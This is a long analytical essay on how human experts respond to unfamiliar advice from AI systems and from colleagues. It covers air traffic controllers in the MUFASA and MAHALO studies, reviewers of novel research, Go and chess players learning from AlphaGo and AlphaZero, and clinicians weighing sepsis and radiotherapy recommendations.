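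The researchers also varied what happened if a controller did nothing for 15 seconds. In one setting the advisory lapsed, and in the other the simulator carried it out. This made no detectable difference, but controllers nearly always answered well before the time ran out, so the result is weak evidence about whether an overseer should have to approve each action or only be able to veto it.

### What safe advisories leave untested

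Controllers in this experiment saw only sound advisories, so they could wrongly reject a sound one but could not wrongly accept a faulty one. Someone who accepted every advisory unread would have made no errors. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how well controllers tell sound advisories from faulty ones (d′).

Suppose overseers accept familiar solutions more often only because familiarity makes them more willing to approve (a shift in c), and no better at spotting faults. A shift large enough to reduce false rejections from 43 to 25 percent would also lead them to approve more faulty plans. An overseer who would have caught 80 percent of faulty plans that looked strange would catch only about 63 percent of those that looked like his or her own work. Westin warns that a system designed to match its user can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs.

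Controllers also lost little by rejecting an advisory, because they could resolve the conflict themselves within seconds, as the instructions had invited them to do. These rejections were false in the sense that the plans were sound, but an expert who prefers a different safe solution and has time to carry it out is not making much of a mistake. An overseer loses far more by rejecting a plan that took days to produce when no alternative is ready.

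The unfamiliar solutions came from human colleagues at the same control centre, who had similar training and worked with the same kind of traffic, so the controllers had probably seen such solutions before. A computer might propose something that no controller would think of. Replays of human work can't show whether controllers would reject more than 43 percent of such solutions.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

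Controllers rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own solutions. Westin reports 64 rejections out of 256, while TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* page, which introduces the follow-up work, gives 61. The follow-up studies examined three possible reasons: that controllers are inconsistent, that they resist advice from a machine, and that the display did not let them understand what they were looking at.

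Westin reanalysed the sixteen Irish controllers' manual solutions to see how consistent they were. Each controller had faced each conflict four times, and counted as consistent if they solved it the same way at least three times. The number of consistent controllers depended on how much detail Westin used to describe a solution. In one scenario, seven controllers were consistent about which aircraft passed ahead, but only one was consistent about which aircraft to move, whether to change its heading or speed, and in which direction. The 63 usable solutions to that conflict took 32 different forms.

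Swedish controllers showed a similar pattern in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015), in which fourteen of them solved the same right-angle conflict four times. Their behaviour was described in four ways, and each controller was consistent in at least three attempts by at least one of these descriptions, though having four to choose from makes consistency easier to find. Only three controllers were consistent by the stricter test of repeatedly turning the same aircraft to the right.

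A MUFASA replay reproduced one solution in full, so a controller who always wanted a certain aircraft to pass ahead might still have disliked the turn they had used to achieve it three weeks earlier. Controllers had also seen how their solutions worked out and may have learned to avoid some of them. Westin suggests that this is one reason they rejected their own solutions faster than their colleagues'.

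Inconsistency is the best supported of the three explanations, but the evidence is indirect. The analysis covers what controllers did by hand, so it does not show whether the replays they later rejected were uncharacteristic of them. If many were, the experiment understates the effect of conformance, because some of the advice meant to be familiar was not.

The study of how an advisory's source affects controllers' responses was much smaller. Five experienced Swedish controllers received 20 advisories in total, each labelled as coming from either "automation" or a "human", meaning another controller. They accepted 19. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution labelled as automation, but a single case is too little to support a conclusion. Other measures came from only four controllers because a technical fault destroyed part of the data.

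On a questionnaire, the five leaned slightly towards the human adviser. The largest difference was on which source had solved conflicts more as they would have, even though both had offered the same kinds of solution. Two of the five also said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with.

Acceptance was 95 percent, compared with 66 percent in the first experiment, and Westin concludes that these controllers seem to have adopted an "accept all" strategy. They normally handled aircraft approaching airports, but in the experiment they worked en-route traffic, with at least 19 aircraft in their sector at any time. The complex scenarios in Ireland had at most 14. Controllers in Ireland accepted more when they were busy, so a heavier load and less familiar work may have pushed acceptance close to 100 percent here. This is a guess, because so few people took part.

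The third follow-up changed the display. Both *Strategic Conformance* and *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, which summarises the display experiment, treat a system's opacity and a mismatch in strategy as separate reasons for rejecting its advice. Nine trainee controllers worked with the original ring and with a richer display, which showed the safe and unsafe combinations of heading and speed as triangles. The richer display made it easier to see where other aircraft were and how they limited the options.

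The trainees accepted 26 of 36 advisories, or 72.2 percent, and the share was the same with each display. They accepted 77.8 percent of advisories that matched their own style and 66.7 percent of those that did not, a difference of two advisories that could easily be due to chance. They said the richer display helped them better understand why the system had suggested a solution, but they also found it more cluttered.

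The richer display may also have changed what the trainees wanted to do. They tended to use more speed changes with it, probably because it showed them options that the ring did not. The researchers had derived each trainee's "own" style from solutions made with the ring, so a solution in that style may not have matched what the trainee preferred with the richer display. Familiarity therefore depends partly on the tools an overseer uses to view the problem.

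### Advice from machine-learning models

MAHALO, a later EU-funded project, gave controllers advice that no colleague had devised. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sets out the idea behind it in a two-by-two table, with strategic conformance on one side and transparency, meaning how much the system shows of its reasons, on the other:

| | The controller does not understand why | The controller understands why |
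|---|---|---|
| The system does "a strange thing" | Stupid AI | Peculiar AI |
| The system does "the right thing" | Confusing AI | Perfect AI |

The table usefully separates odd proposals from unexplained ones. But in its second row, "right" means what the controller would have done, and a strange solution may also be right. The table leaves out plan quality, so a system that confidently repeats the controller's own mistake, with a clear explanation, would count as perfect.

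The project's experiment, which Westin, Borst and colleagues describe in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. After the loss of two people's data, the analysis covered 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, most of them with long experience. Each first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they returned to supervise an automated system that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever it found a conflict. The proposals came from three sources:

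- a personal model, which imitated the individual controller;
- a group model, which a neural network had learned from the controllers' combined solutions;
- an optimised model, which used no controller's solutions and sought to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

The researchers combined each of these with three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest added a written explanation that included the distance the system aimed to keep between the two aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two scenarios.

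Controllers could accept a proposal as it stood, adjust its heading by a few degrees, reverse the direction of the turn or change the altitude instead. Only the Swedish group could reject it outright. The options to change a proposal capture cases where an overseer likes most of a plan and repairs the rest, which a choice between accepting and rejecting would miss.

The effect of conformance changed direction from one scenario to another:

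| Simulation | Controllers agreed more with | Controllers agreed less with |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | optimised advice | personal and group advice |
| Italy, scenario B | no overall difference | no overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | personal and optimised advice | group advice |
| Sweden, scenario B | personal and group advice | optimised advice |

Controllers' actions broadly followed the same pattern. In the first Italian scenario, they generally accepted optimised advice as given and made small changes to the other kinds. On average, they changed the planned distance between the aircraft by 0.5 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and by 1.6 when it was personal. In the second Swedish scenario, they generally accepted personal and group advice as given and often changed the optimised advice.

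The Italian controllers preferred a machine's solution to one modelled on their own, which appears to contradict MUFASA, but the labels "personal" and "optimised" are unreliable. Each personal model was based on six solutions to the same conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The optimised models also differed between countries. In Italy the model proposed a small, early turn with a target separation of about seven nautical miles, while in Sweden it proposed a much later turn with a target of more than ten.

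The preference for familiar solutions is more consistent when similarity is measured by controllers' own ratings. After each response, controllers rated how closely the system's solution matched what they would have done. In the first Italian scenario, they rated the optimised advice as more similar than the advice from their personal models. In both Swedish scenarios, too, they agreed more with the kinds of advice they found more similar.

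These ratings also have a weakness, because controllers rated agreement, similarity and understanding together, in a single pause immediately after responding to the proposal. A controller who has just accepted a proposal may well conclude that they would have done the same anyway. The MUFASA researchers avoided this problem by deciding in advance which solutions counted as the controller's own, but their method depended on controllers being more consistent than they were.

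### When an explanation reveals a disagreement

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to more transparent advice, which came with more information. But transparency had no significant main effect on any measure, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In the second Italian scenario, greater transparency raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice.

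Westin and colleagues found a possible reason in how far apart controllers had kept aircraft during the manual session. They split each national group in half by how close each controller's usual separation was to the one the optimised model aimed for. As transparency increased, controllers whose separation was closer to the model's responded to the optimised advice as well as before or better. The others generally responded less well and tended to make more changes to the advice.

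In the second Italian scenario, for example, the median controller in the closer half left the planned separation unchanged after reading the full explanation, while the median controller in the further half changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. The explanation stated the system's target distance, so a controller who preferred a different one could see the disagreement and act on it.

The evidence for this is thin, because each half had only seven or nine controllers. If the researchers compared the halves on all seven measures, at each level of transparency and in every scenario, they made 84 comparisons, of which about four would be statistically significant by chance. Eleven were, and in ten of those the closer half responded more favourably. That is more than chance would suggest, but the measures overlap so much that the ten results are far from independent. The pattern also had exceptions,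 such as the first Italian scenario, where the further half agreed more with the optimised advice when the system gave no explanation.

Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help people judge whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding won't necessarily increase acceptance. That seems right, but the value of transparency depends on what the disagreement is about. All the optimised advice aimed for more than the five-mile minimum separation, so the controllers who changed it were mostly acting on a preference. If the system had aimed for four miles, the same line of text would have shown them that the plan was dangerous.

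## How expert reviewers judge methods new to their field

The air traffic controllers believed a machine had produced the advice they saw, so some of their resistance to unfamiliar solutions may have been resistance to machines. Peer review shows how experts react when no machine is involved. Scientists regularly judge each other's plans, including ones that combine ideas nobody has combined before, and critics have long complained that reviewers punish such work.

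### A randomised review of research proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on endocrine (hormonal) disease and received 150. Its 142 reviewers, all accomplished researchers at the school, each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers received proposals at random and did not know who had written them.

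A proposal can be unfamiliar because it lies outside the reviewer's specialty or because it is new to everyone. Boudreau and colleagues measured both using the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. They based a reviewer's distance from a proposal on how little its keywords overlapped with those of the reviewer's own publications. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life science papers. A typical proposal had about 12 keywords, or 66 pairs.

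Reviewers gave higher scores to work outside their own specialty, with the most distant reviewers scoring proposals about one point higher than the closest ones did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so distance itself caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more about a proposal, and that many of the extra things they notice are flaws. Being unfamiliar with a subject therefore doesn't necessarily make an overseer reject a plan. The MUFASA controllers did reject colleagues' solutions more often than their own, but they had a preferred solution to compare them with, which a reviewer from another specialty may not have.

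Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for other differences. That estimate assumes scores changed with novelty in a straight line. In fact, a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell largely on the most novel fifth of proposals.

This penalty could reflect lower quality in the more novel proposals. The researchers could randomise who reviewed a proposal but not how novel it was, so they had to adjust for its topic, its length, the author's publication record and several other features. They had the necessary information for only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each, which is a small sample for so many adjustments. Before any adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03. A relationship that rises and then falls can produce a weak correlation, but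 the size of the penalty depends on the adjustments.

Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel research may have worse prospects on average. They point out that its results should also vary more, yet reviewers' scores were no more spread out for novel proposals. This is weak evidence of bias, because the spread of scores measures how much reviewers disagree, and reviewers could all agree that a project is risky. Nobody observed what the rejected proposals would have achieved, so the study cannot show how many of the low scores were mistakes.

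*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence from Veugelers and colleagues that the European Research Council penalises high-risk research when choosing what to fund. According to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a bias against applicants with a history of such research arises mainly in the council's first round, when panel members see only a brief project description and a CV.

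### Why journals seem to favour novelty

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, came to a different conclusion about finished papers. They examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. Novel manuscripts did better, mainly because of the editors:

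| Stage | Who decides | Advantage of the most novel fifth over the least novel fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the manuscript out for review | Editors | 5.6 percentage points |
| Recommending acceptance, revision or rejection | Outside reviewers | No clear difference |
| Final decision, given equally favourable reviews | Editors | 7.0 percentage points |
| Acceptance overall | | 5.9 percentage points |

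The average acceptance rate was 32 percent, so an advantage of 5.9 points is substantial. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, the advantage at the final stage was 18 points. But across all the journals, manuscripts also did better if most of their references were conventional, which suggests that readers accept a new idea more easily when it comes with plenty of familiar material.

Teplitskiy and colleagues use a model by Gross and Bergstrom to explain why funders and journals differ. A result can surprise experts only if they thought it unlikely beforehand. Suppose reviewers give a surprising hypothesis a 20 percent chance of being true and a conventional one a 70 percent chance, and that the surprising one would be worth 3 points if true and the conventional one 1 point. As proposals, their expected values are 0.6 and 0.7, so an unbiased panel funds the conventional one. If experiments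 then confirm both, the surprising one is worth more, so an unbiased editor prefers it.

An overseer usually sees an AI system's plan before anyone has carried it out, so some reluctance to approve an unfamiliar one is reasonable until there is evidence that it works.

Missing data may also explain some of the disagreement. Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure a rejected manuscript's novelty only if the manuscript later appeared elsewhere, and their data lack about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 conventional manuscripts and accepts 30 of each. If researchers can later trace only 25 of the rejected novel manuscripts but 35 of the rejected conventional ones, the acceptance rate will appear to be 55 percent for novel work and 46 percent for conventional work. A check that measured the novelty of some *Cell* manuscripts as first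 submitted gave consistent results, which makes severe distortion less likely.

### When the author is a machine

Reviewers could mark down an AI-written research idea both for its novelty and because a machine wrote it, which is a form of algorithm aversion. These penalties call for different remedies. Hiding the author's identity should remove the penalty for machine authorship, but it may not remove the one for novelty. Reviewers in the medical school competition did not see names and still gave the most novel proposals lower scores.

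The kind of work probably matters too. An AI-written research idea is a proposal, while a mathematical proof is closer to a finished paper because reviewers can check the whole argument, sometimes by computer. If Gross and Bergstrom are right, we should expect reviewers to hold strangeness against the idea more than against the proof.

### Move 37

In board games, experts can sometimes check a machine's odd choice afterward. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, one of whom thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had earlier lost to AlphaGo, called the move strange but beautiful, as Haikara reported in an interview with a member of AlphaGo's team.

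AlphaGo won the second game of its match against Lee Sedol after playing move 37, which Google estimated a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. It won the match by four games to one. Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. These odds measure how rarely people would choose a move, which is a poor guide to whether the move is good. An overseer who vetoed every move that unlikely would have blocked both.

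Nobody had to approve move 37, and players had plenty of time to study it afterwards. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, traced how professional play changed between 1980 and 2026. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when many unsettled groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another, so one move can affect several parts of the board. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its old level.

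The rise began well before AlphaGo, when Go programs were improving but much weaker, so AlphaGo cannot be the only cause. Still, professionals' opening strategies changed fastest soon after AlphaGo's victory. Earlier studies that Cerioli and colleagues cite link exposure to AI in board games with better and more novel moves, but also with players converging on fewer patterns.

Professional Go players now play slightly closer to the previous move, and more often in contact with the opponent's stones, than players did before 2016. A mixed group of tournament programs does the reverse, so professionals have not simply copied where the programs place their stones. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while those programs' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still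 find them harder to handle.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. They looked for similar knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games, and tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

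The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that distinguished its chosen line of play from inferior lines in its search. They treated each pattern as a candidate "concept" and kept it only if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed the concepts that human games represented just as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

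In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance justifies this apparent waste of time because it exposes Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. Without it, White would be losing after the sacrifice. A strong player has little reason to prefer AlphaZero's first move on its own, but can work out what it achieves after seeing the whole line.

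Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
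| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but its size is much less certain than reported.

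It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to that. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped settle this, but very few world champions are available to recruit. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

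The study, like the MUFASA experiment, used only advice the researchers considered sound, so it does not show whether the grandmasters became better at catching a machine's bad moves.

Even so, experts in both games came to use ideas that had looked wrong to them, and the games made this unusually easy. A player can see what a strange move leads to, try it in another game and know the result within hours. Professionals also have a strong reason to learn, since an opponent who adopts a better method will beat them. Reviewers of research proposals seldom get such feedback. One reason is that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects funders turn down, according to an estimate that Boudreau and colleagues cite.

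## Clinicians offered treatments chosen by methods they cannot trace

Unlike a chess player who tries a strange move, a doctor in intensive care may never find out whether a strange dose worked, because some patients recover after poor treatment and others die after the best available. This is a particular problem with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. When a doctor turns down a dose that an AI system recommends, it is often impossible to tell whether the doctor rejected a good recommendation or was right to be cautious.

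### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It used reinforcement learning, a method for finding which actions lead to the best results in the long run. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, describe the procedure, which they repeated on the records of 18,143 patients:

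1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps, and sort the steps into 750 "states" with similar vital signs and laboratory results.
2. Sort the treatments into 25 combinations, from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.
3. Count how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment.
4. Reward survival and penalise death.
5. Work out which treatment in each state leads to the best outcome on average.

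In simplified form, the value of giving treatment a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where T is the share of patients who moved from s to s′ after that treatment. V is the value of being in s′, on a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival. Suppose that after extra fluid, 60 percent of patients in some state moved to a state worth 70 and the rest to one worth 10. Extra fluid is then worth 46. If 75 percent reached the better state after a vasopressor, the vasopressor is worth 55, and the system recommends it. Better choices in one state raise the value of the states that lead to it, so the program repeats the calculation until no recommendation changes.

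A doctor can follow this outline and still be unable to trace a particular dose, because it depends on thousands of counts across hundreds of states. None of the steps involves a physiological reason for giving the drug.

The resulting doses differ from usual practice. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, a comparison of several such systems, reports that the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally give fluids until the patient stops improving and add vasopressors only if blood pressure is still too low.

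One possible reason is that the system had a different goal. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) say in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they rewarded survival at 90 days because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can reduce long-term survival. A system that copied doctors would have repeated any mistake of this kind that they made.

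The difference could also come from gaps in the records. Suppose doctors tended to give vasopressors early to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how they looked. Those patients would survive more often, so the system would overestimate the drug's benefit. A doctor who sees only the recommended dose cannot tell a discovery from this kind of error.

The developers restricted the system to treatments that doctors had used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen more than 5 percent of the time, and in the other 237 its choice was rarer. Most of its proposals therefore had precedent, but many were treatments that few doctors would have given that patient.

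### Why critics doubted the evaluation

Nobody had treated patients according to the AI Clinician's policy, so its developers had to estimate from old records how well it would have done. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have recommended:

estimated value = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

R is the patient's outcome, and w is large when the doctors' treatments agreed with the system's and close to zero when they did not. A stay in these records lasted about 14 steps on average. If doctors and the system had a 50% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, they would agree throughout in only about one stay in 16,000. An estimate for thousands of patients can therefore depend on a small and unusual group of them.

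In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged how the system had been evaluated by showing that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the treatment doctors gave. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method evaluates such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that their system could not have benefited from this because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and a much smaller set of patients.

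The reply explains the odd result but also acknowledges that the method can rank an absurd policy above real care. The system recommends more drugs, which rules out the crudest version of the problem, but subtler differences between the patients counted in the evaluation and those left out could still favour the system. The developers had also found that patients did best when their doses were closest to the recommended ones. This suggests that the recommendations help, but doctors may depart furthest from typical doses when a patient is unusually ill, which could also explain the worse outcomes.

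Komorowski and colleagues shared the caution of doctors who hesitated to follow the system. They described it as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### How intensive-care doctors responded

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the AI Clinician's recommendations changed doctors' prescriptions. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each used a computer to prescribe both drugs for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

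| Information shown | Average difference in fluid from doctors without advice | Average difference in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.04 mcg/kg per minute |
| AI's dose | 90 ml per hour | 0.05 mcg/kg per minute |
| AI's dose with explanation | 85 ml per hour | 0.05 mcg/kg per minute |

Only the changes with AI advice were statistically significant. The two kinds of advice contained different doses, so this does not show that doctors trusted the AI more than they trusted their colleagues. It also does not show whether the changes were good for patients, since nobody knew the best dose.

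The explanations made little difference, and some doctors complained that the measurements listed did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a system may be useful because it finds patterns doctors do not see, but an accurate explanation of such a pattern is likely to look wrong to them.

Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study gives a better idea of what doctors were thinking. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system to talk through four real cases, three of them with advice from the rebuilt AI Clinician. The researchers chose cases where the system disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

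| Response | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | Kept to their own plan in all 21 decisions |
| Negotiated | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others, but made half of their 36 decisions without it |
| Considered | 3 | Accepted the whole recommendation in 3 decisions and none of it in 6 |
| Trusted | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

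Clinicians chose the same overall treatment as the AI in about 42 percent of cases when they saw its advice, compared with 33 percent when they did not. When the advice came with an explanation, they rated it as more useful but agreed with it about as often.

Some of the clinicians' objections were sound whether or not the dose was right. Eleven wanted to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help, and the AI had no access to the findings of such an examination. Others objected to a recommendation of 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one compared to "sprinkling water on her". They had noticed a real defect, because the amount was an artefact of how the developers had divided doses into five levels.

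Other objections had more to do with unfamiliarity. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the standard guidelines, and one rejected early vasopressors, saying, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." But a system meant to improve on usual practice has to depart from it somewhere, and Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that early vasopressors can help. Another clinician in effect asked for strategic conformance, saying a system would be convincing if it matched their own decisions 95 percent of the time.

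The study cannot show how many rejections were mistakes. Some of these objections would be good reasons to pause even if the recommended dose turned out to be best, because an overseer can act only on what is known at the time.

### When researchers decide which doses are unsafe

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tried to get around the missing answer by writing the recommendations themselves. Thirty-eight doctors visited a simulated intensive-care ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, four with a safe recommendation and two with an unsafe one (an extreme overdose or underdose). The doctors believed that a real AI system had produced all the recommendations.

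Doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if these were about to be carried out automatically. In signal detection terms, that is a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.2, so they distinguished the two fairly well and leaned slightly towards rejection. The paper's headline figure of 92 percent for unsafe advice is not comparable with the 29 percent for safe advice, because only the 92 percent includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

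Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, so the 29 percent may overstate the rate of false rejection. A dose can be safe and still be worse than the one the doctor had in mind. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients.

The researchers designed the "unsafe" doses so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate, and a panel of specialists agreed that they were. The experiment therefore shows that doctors can recognise an extreme departure from normal practice, but not whether they would recognise one that saves lives. Festor and colleagues call this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which an AI system may do better than doctors on average but be wrong in some cases, without indicating which.

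Nineteen of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group this size.

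Doctors also did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor after seeing unsafe advice. Perhaps they should have, but they may already have known enough to reject such an extreme dose. Harder cases would better test whether doctors investigate advice that puzzles them.

### Improving on weak advice

The AI Clinician is now old, and researchers have since built many other models for treating sepsis. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report a newer experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They note that earlier evaluations, including a 2025 study on when to start the drug vasopressin, judged the models' recommendations without involving the clinicians who would use them.

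Their own model finds the 100 most similar cases in past records and recommends whichever treatment was followed by the fewest deaths. In a test on the records of 6,928 patients, it appeared to do better overall than the doctors who had treated them. But its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments differed greatly. Doctors most want help with such cases, even though that is where they have the most reason to be cautious about the model's advice.

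The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each between October and December 2025. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
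| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did better than unaided doctors, although that difference could be due to chance.

The share of doctors choosing exactly what the AI recommended rose from 8 to 27 percent, and it rose about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good, which suggests some over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, doctors seemed more likely to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor. These neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further away.

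Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation makes doctors reconsider the case. The direct evidence is thin, since only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder. Still, a doctor who changes half of a poor plan may have used it well, even if a count of approvals and rejections would show only a rejection.

The specialists' ratings are better than no standard, but they have the same limitation as the panel in the simulation. If the AI had found a better treatment than any the specialists would choose, the experiment would have scored it as poor advice and any doctor's correction as an improvement.

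### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in real treatment

A radiotherapy plan specifies how radiation will reach a tumour while sparing the organs around it. Before anyone is treated, a doctor can check the planned dose to each organ without knowing how a computer arrived at it. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) compared machine and human plans for treating prostate cancer in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*. Their program learned from previously treated patients, as Borfitz (2021) explains in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, so its plans were probably more familiar to doctors than the AI Clinician's doses.

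Doctors at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto saw two plans for each patient, one from the program and one from a person, without being told which was which. They reviewed plans for 50 past patients first, then for 50 new patients, who received the treatment the doctor chose.

| | Simulated review | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human plan | 83% | 61% |

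The machine plans remained almost as acceptable, but doctors chose them much less often when a patient's treatment depended on it. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that simulated studies may not capture how doctors make decisions about real patients, according to AuntMinnie's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*

Ordinary algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did not know which plan came from the machine. Some may have guessed from its style, and a guess might have influenced their choice more once a real patient was involved. Doctors may have looked more carefully and noticed small flaws they had missed in the simulation, in which case the lower figure reflects better judgement. Or they may have been cautious and picked whichever plan looked more like their usual work. The two phases also involved different patients, so the plans may have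 differed in quality.

The percentages are consistent with all of these explanations. Each patient could receive only one plan, so nobody knows how the same patient would have fared with the other. Clinicians, like the air traffic controllers, also lost little by rejecting a machine's plan, because a good alternative was ready. The hospital was evidently satisfied with the machine-generated plans, since it went on to use them for most of its prostate cancer patients.

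### Which radiologists questioned their AI tools

A diagnosis, unlike a choice of treatment, usually has a correct answer, but a radiologist may have to decide long before anyone knows it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied such decisions in three departments of a large American hospital. They observed radiologists at work for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019. The radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the AI's results, which came without reasons and disagreed with them in most of the cases observed.

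| Task | What the AI showed | How radiologists usually responded |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around possible nodules on a CT scan | Investigated the result and often changed their opinion |
| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspicious areas on a mammogram | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result |
| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | Looked again at the X-ray and kept their own estimate |

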